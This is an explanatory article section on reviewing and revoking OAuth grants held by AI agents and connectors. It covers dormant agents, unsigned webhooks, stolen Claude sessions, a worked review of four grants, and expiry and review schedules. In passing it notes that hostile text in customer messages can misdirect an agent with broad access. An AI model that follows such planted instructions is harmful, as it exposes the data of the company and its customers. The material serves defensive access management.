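The safest arrangement is to name both the employee and the assistant, and allow only what both may do. The assistant could then attach a file to ticket 42 only if the employee may edit that ticket and the company lets assistants add attachments. Microsoft's delegated access already works roughly like this, but the application's permissions are usually broad scopes, such as reading all files. The check would be more useful if administrators could also exclude an assistant from particular folders and ticket queues.

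This takes more work because somebody has to maintain a second set of permissions, and authorization servers aren't required to issue tokens that name both parties. Under Enterprise-Managed Authorization, the identity provider's statement names both the employee and the client, but the employee's groups and roles determine the access granted.

Giving an agent a restricted identity limits what can be exposed or damaged through theft, a hostile instruction or a mistake. It's most worthwhile for agents that work unattended or serve many people. If one employee supervises the assistant, a token that names them both would at least show afterwards whether she or the assistant attached the file.

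## Access review: finding and removing grants that are no longer needed

Narrow tokens and separate identities limit what an agent can do while it has work, but someone still has to revoke its access when the work ends. Access review means checking who or what holds which permissions and whether each one is still needed. Companies are used to doing this for employees, and the personnel department can tell them who has left, but no equivalent department tracks which agents are no longer in use.

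Arrakis Security examined thousands of agents in its customers' live systems over 12 weeks. About 76% of the enabled agents hadn't run in the past 60 days, and 44% hadn't run in 180, according to Help Net Security's *Forgotten AI agents may still access sensitive company data*. Nineteen percent used keys and tokens that never expire. Arrakis's chief executive, Tal Baron, says "nobody removes anything, because in most companies nobody owns it".

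The percentages come from one security company's customers, who may not be typical. They are shares of agents rather than companies, so a few customers with many abandoned experiments could account for much of the total.

### Idle agents that still have a job

Some idle agents are working as intended. An agent that prepares a quarterly report runs about every 91 days, so about a third of the time it has been idle for more than 60 days. Some of the 32% of agents that had been idle for 60 to 180 days could therefore be quarterly agents, but the 44% can't be unless they missed a run.

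Other agents run only when an event triggers them. OpenAI lets eligible users create a ChatGPT task that starts when a new Gmail message matches certain conditions, such as a particular sender. A company might set one up for emails from a regulator, and it could go years without running and still be needed. A long time since last use is a good reason to ask about an agent, but not enough reason to delete it.

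An idle agent can still be dangerous if outsiders can start it. About a quarter of the dormant agents had an unsigned webhook that outsiders could use. A webhook is a web address where other software sends a message to start the agent, and without a signature the agent can't check who sent it. In some cases, anyone who knew the address could start the agent, which would then run with its stored credentials. Dormant agents don't seem to be much worse than others, since 22.9% of all the agents had some kind of unsecured trigger. But fewer people are likely to notice when a forgotten agent starts running.

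Material Security's *The OAuth & Google Workspace Risk Report* counts grants instead of agents, and includes apps that don't use AI. Across 20 companies' Google Workspace environments, the median company had 1,760 grants, and 51.5% of all grants had been unused for at least 90 days. People seem to abandon grants with full Gmail access less often than others, but 1,526 of those 4,335 grants, or about 35%, were still dormant.

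Material sells a product that finds such grants, and it doesn't explain how it chose the 20 companies. Its figures may also overstate the danger slightly. If Google still cancels refresh tokens after six months without use, some of the oldest dormant grants may no longer give anyone access.

### How companies keep track

Few companies seem to have a good routine for finding these grants, though the evidence is thin. In *Automating OAuth Grant Management*, Hutchinson (2026) reports on Material's survey of 45 security leaders, in which 45% said they were neglecting to manage OAuth apps and 33% relied on manual work. That leaves about ten people with dedicated tools or automated controls, so the finding that 67% of respondents with a tool were still worried is based on six or seven answers.

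One of the survey's figures has also changed as articles repeated it. Hutchinson writes that 80% rated automating this work as a "significant" or "critical" priority. A contributed article in The Hacker News that promotes Material's product says instead that 80% consider unmanaged grants a critical or significant risk, and Security Point Break's *The app you forgot about is still reading your email* (2026) repeats that version. The two statements aren't equivalent, because a security leader might want automation just to save time.

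A larger problem is that companies often don't record an owner when they create an agent. According to the Cloud Security Alliance's *79% of IT Pros Feel Ill-Equipped to Prevent Attacks Via Non-Human Identities* (2026), a press release about a survey with the vendor Oasis Security, 78% of organisations have no policy for creating AI identities. If nobody recorded who wanted an agent and why, a reviewer a year later won't know whom to ask whether it still needs its access.

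### Grants an administrator may be unable to see

In late August 2026 Anthropic warned some users that criminals had taken over their Claude accounts. According to Malwarebytes' *Infostealers are hijacking Claude accounts at users’ expense* (2026), malware on the users' computers had copied their login sessions. A browser keeps the session in a cookie, a small piece of data that lets a website recognise someone who has already logged in, so the thieves didn't need a password or a second factor. According to Anthropic's email, quoted in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Warns Hackers Are Stealing Claude Sessions To Hijack Accounts*, the malware included Lumma, which also infected the Context.ai employee's computer.

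The reported harm was fairly mild. The thieves used up the victims' paid allowance, and Anthropic signed the victims out, removed their saved cards and refunded the charges it identified as unauthorised. Signing out cancels the stolen session everywhere, but Anthropic warned, in a passage quoted in eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Warning*, that it doesn't remove the malware, which could steal the next session the same way.

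A thief with a stolen session could plausibly read the victim's mail through a connector, though none of these reports describes a case. According to Anthropic, switching a connector off in one conversation leaves Claude signed in to the outside service, and the user can switch it on again in any conversation. The thief could presumably switch it back on too and ask Claude to search the victim's Gmail. By default, Claude asks for approval before it sends or forwards mail, but the thief could give that approval.

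An employee might connect her work Gmail to a personal Claude account. Aaron Parecki, a co-author of the OAuth 2.1 draft, told Security Point Break that administrators don't see employees' connections "unless the thing they're connecting to exposes it", and called this a huge blind spot.

According to Google, an administrator can list the outside apps that have accessed the company's data, with each app's number of users and scopes, although new apps typically take a day or two to appear. Google's *OAuth log events* describes a log of which employee authorised which app. Software can also list and delete the tokens one employee has issued, using the interface described in Google's *REST Resource*. The administrator could therefore see that this employee had connected Claude, and could remove the connection.

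The administrator might still not know which Claude account was involved. The records listed in Google's *OAuth Token Audit Activity Events* include the app's name, its identifier and the scopes, but not the user's account at the outside service. If the company also uses Claude, a connection to a personal account may look the same as an approved one. Anthropic's warning went to the account holder, so the company might never hear about the theft.

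An administrator can find some connections made through personal Claude accounts by comparing the employees who have granted Claude access at Google with the members of the company's Claude workspace. An employee who has granted access but isn't a member has probably used a personal account. The comparison misses employees who have both a personal and a workspace account.

Prevention works better, at least for companies on Anthropic's Enterprise plan. Anthropic's *Restrict verified-domain connectors to your enterprise* describes a setting that stops people from connecting their work Gmail to a personal Claude account, once the company has verified its domain and turned the setting on. Anthropic's *Enforce network-level access control with Tenant Restrictions* describes another setting, which blocks personal accounts on the company's network but not on an ordinary home connection. Companies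 on cheaper plans can block Claude at Google, but that also cuts off the accounts they have approved.

Parecki's point applies more fully to smaller services. Security Point Break says most young software companies don't build tools that let an administrator see such grants. For those services, a reviewer may have to ask employees to check their own account settings.

### Reviewing four grants

In this example, an administrator is reviewing the grants below. The company and its staff are invented, but Clockwise was a real scheduling product that shut down on 27 March 2026. Material found that Clockwise still had access to calendars and staff directories across dozens of company accounts.

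| | Support assistant | Clockwise | Refund report | Personal Claude account |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner | Support manager | Nobody | Finance manager | A salesperson |
| Purpose | Answer customers | Schedule meetings | Add up refunds each quarter | Summarise long email threads |
| Scopes | Read and send mail | Directory and calendar | Read all tickets, write to a shared folder | Read and send mail |
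| Last use | Today | March | 71 days ago | Yesterday |
| Outside text read | Customers' emails | Meeting invitations | Customers' tickets | Anyone's emails |
| Ways to send data out | Email | Invitations | Folder that outside accountants can open | Email |
| Decision | Keep, with approval before sending | Revoke and block | Keep, but narrow | Revoke and replace |

Revoking Clockwise's grant is an easy decision because nobody can use the product any more, while anyone who obtained its stored tokens might still be able to read the calendars. The administrator should also block the app, because employees can grant access again after a revocation, as 1Password's *Block third-party apps in Google Workspace* points out.

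The refund report's access would fail a test for use in the past 60 days, even though the finance manager needs the report. The report uses only amounts and dates, so the administrator can limit the agent to those fields in the refund queue. Customers' messages then can't misdirect the agent, because it can't read them. If the agent uses a key that never expires, the administrator should replace it with one that expires shortly after the next report.

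The salesperson used the personal Claude account yesterday, so a reviewer who checked only last use would have approved the grant. The purpose is reasonable, but a personal account is the wrong place for it. The administrator can delete the token at Google and offer a company account instead. Deleting the token doesn't remove what Claude has already read. According to Anthropic's *Use Google Workspace connectors*, data fetched through the connectors stays with the chat, so the salesperson also has to delete the old chats.

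The support assistant is the riskiest of the four and the one the company most wants to keep. It has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and reviewers can't remove any of them without removing a feature. If the assistant is Claude, an owner of the company's Team or Enterprise workspace can at least prevent employees from letting it send mail without asking them first. On the Google side, the administrator can restrict the app to specified scopes so that it can't later add access to files.

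The "last use" row may be hard to fill in. Google's log can record each call an app makes, including the method and response size, which would show when the app last did something and which scopes it never uses. But Google provides these records only with some editions, such as Enterprise Standard and Enterprise Plus. A recent call also doesn't prove that anyone still needs the app, since a calendar tool may keep syncing every hour after its user stops using it.

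The company also has far more than four grants. The median company in Material's report has 1,760, and reviewing them at five minutes each would take about 147 hours, or nearly four working weeks. Reviewing app by app is quicker but would miss the salesperson's grant, which is wrong only because of the account it goes to.

### Is quarterly review often enough?

A review every 90 days sounds reasonable, but many connectors change in the meantime. PromptArmor found that 37% changed in about six weeks, or 42 days. If every connector changes at the same constant rate, independently of what happened before, the chance that one gets through 42 days unchanged is 0.63. Ninety days is 2.14 times as long, so the share that changes between reviews is:

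1 − 0.63^(90/42) ≈ 0.63, or 63%

The real share is probably lower because some connectors change repeatedly while others hardly change, and each connector counts only once. Suppose half of all connectors never change and the other half have a 74% chance of changing in six weeks. The overall six-week share is still 37%, but the 90-day share is only 47%. If the connectors that changed in the first six weeks are the only ones that ever change, the share stays at 37%.

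PromptArmor's totals suggest that changes bunch together. Connectors averaged fewer than three changes each. If those changes had been spread at random, only about 7% of connectors would have had none, but 63% did. Some of this bunching is because developers often release several changes at once, which wouldn't by itself lower the 90-day estimate.

Between 37% and 63% of a reviewer's approvals would then be out of date by the next quarterly review. Many of the changes are minor, and few connectors go from read-only to write access. But a reviewer who checks once a quarter would discover such a change 45 days late on average.

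Attackers can act much faster than a periodic review. The thefts through Drift lasted about ten days, so a quarterly review had roughly a one-in-nine chance of falling within that period. Even then, a reviewer would have seen nothing strange about the grant, because the tokens were genuine. Periodic review helps against theft mainly by reducing the number of grants that exist before an attacker arrives.

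### Expiry without a reviewer

Quarterly review is slow to remove even abandoned grants. Suppose that at each review, the company revokes every grant that has been unused for at least 90 days. A grant last used just after one review would fall just short of the limit at the next, so it would survive for almost 180 days after its last use. The average for abandoned grants would be 135 days. Automatic revocation after 90 days without use would reduce this to 90 days for every abandoned grant.

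Automatic expiry also fails in predictable ways. An agent that runs once a quarter could lose its access the day before its next run. The salesperson's grant would never expire, because he uses it every day. Ending every grant on a fixed date, used or not, would remove both kinds of unnecessary access, but employees would then see more consent screens and probably read them less carefully.

Expiring ordinary employees' grants after a period without use is still a good default, because an employee who needs the app again can usually reconnect it in a minute. An unattended agent with a fixed key may break without anyone noticing when its access expires, so its owner should get a warning first, and the expiry date should fit the agent's schedule.

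The Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP), a non-profit that publishes lists of common software risks, ranks identity and privilege abuse third on its list for AI agents. *OWASP ASI03* (2026), a guide to that entry by the security company Adversa AI, recommends credentials that last only as long as the task. It describes an agent that summarises support tickets. The agent starts with email access, and somebody adds another system in each of the next five months, until it can also reach the company's database and software deployment.

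Adversa also suggests flagging tokens older than 90 days for rotation (replacement with new ones). Rotation limits how long a stolen token works, but the agent in Adversa's example would keep its unnecessary access to the database each time its token was replaced. Somebody also has to decide whether to renew the permission itself.

### Review when something changes

A company can also review a grant after certain events, such as when the agent gets a new scope or a new tool that can write data, the agent's owner leaves, a vendor is breached or shuts down, or a project or contract ends.

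An attacker used Zscaler's leftover Drift token within weeks of the company's last use of Drift, so even a 90-day expiry would have come too late. Zscaler could have checked more safely whether anything still depended on the access by switching it off and waiting to see if anything broke.

Changes to an agent's access or tools can be hard to detect. Google logs each new authorisation, and an administrator can set up alerts based on that log. However, the standard alert rules can't filter by scope, so an administrator can't limit alerts to apps that request permission to read mail. A new tool that works under a previously granted scope doesn't require a new authorisation. To detect one, the company needs a notice from the agent's vendor or has to compare the connector's current tool list with the one it approved.

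The article in The Hacker News argues for continuously monitoring what apps do instead of reviewing them periodically. It is right that a check at installation would have found nothing wrong with Drift. But the product it promotes monitors Google Workspace, while most of the known Drift thefts happened in Salesforce. The export from Cloudflare's account also took only about three minutes, so a person responding to an alert would probably have been too late to stop it.

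Periodic review is still needed to find grants that are active and unchanged but unnecessary. Software can detect that the salesperson's connection is in use, but it can't easily determine that a company account would have been enough. If expiry and change alerts handle the other cases, reviewers have fewer grants to check and can spend more than a few seconds on each.

### When reviewers approve everything

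If reviewers approve every grant without really checking, the review may be worse than none, because it leaves a record that somebody checked. Reviewers have an incentive to approve, since revoking a grant that a colleague needs quickly brings a complaint, while keeping an unnecessary one will probably never cause them trouble.

Access reviewers may miss grants that should be removed, just as the coding testers in Anthropic's experiment missed most of the dangerous commands. A manager with several hundred rows to approve before a deadline is in a similar position to those testers, although the result doesn't carry over directly because they were approving single commands in the middle of other work.

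It would help if access ended unless its owner gave a reason to renew it, because grants would then lapse when a busy manager ignored the list. The reason should be specific enough for someone else to check, such as "adds up refunds for the quarterly accounts". Somebody has to reject vague reasons like "needed for work", which a manager could otherwise type in every row.

A company could also use Anthropic's method to measure how carefully its reviewers read. Before the review, the security team adds a few fictitious entries that an attentive reviewer should reject, such as a scheduling tool with permission to delete mail. If the reviewers approve them, the company has little reason to trust the other approvals from that review.
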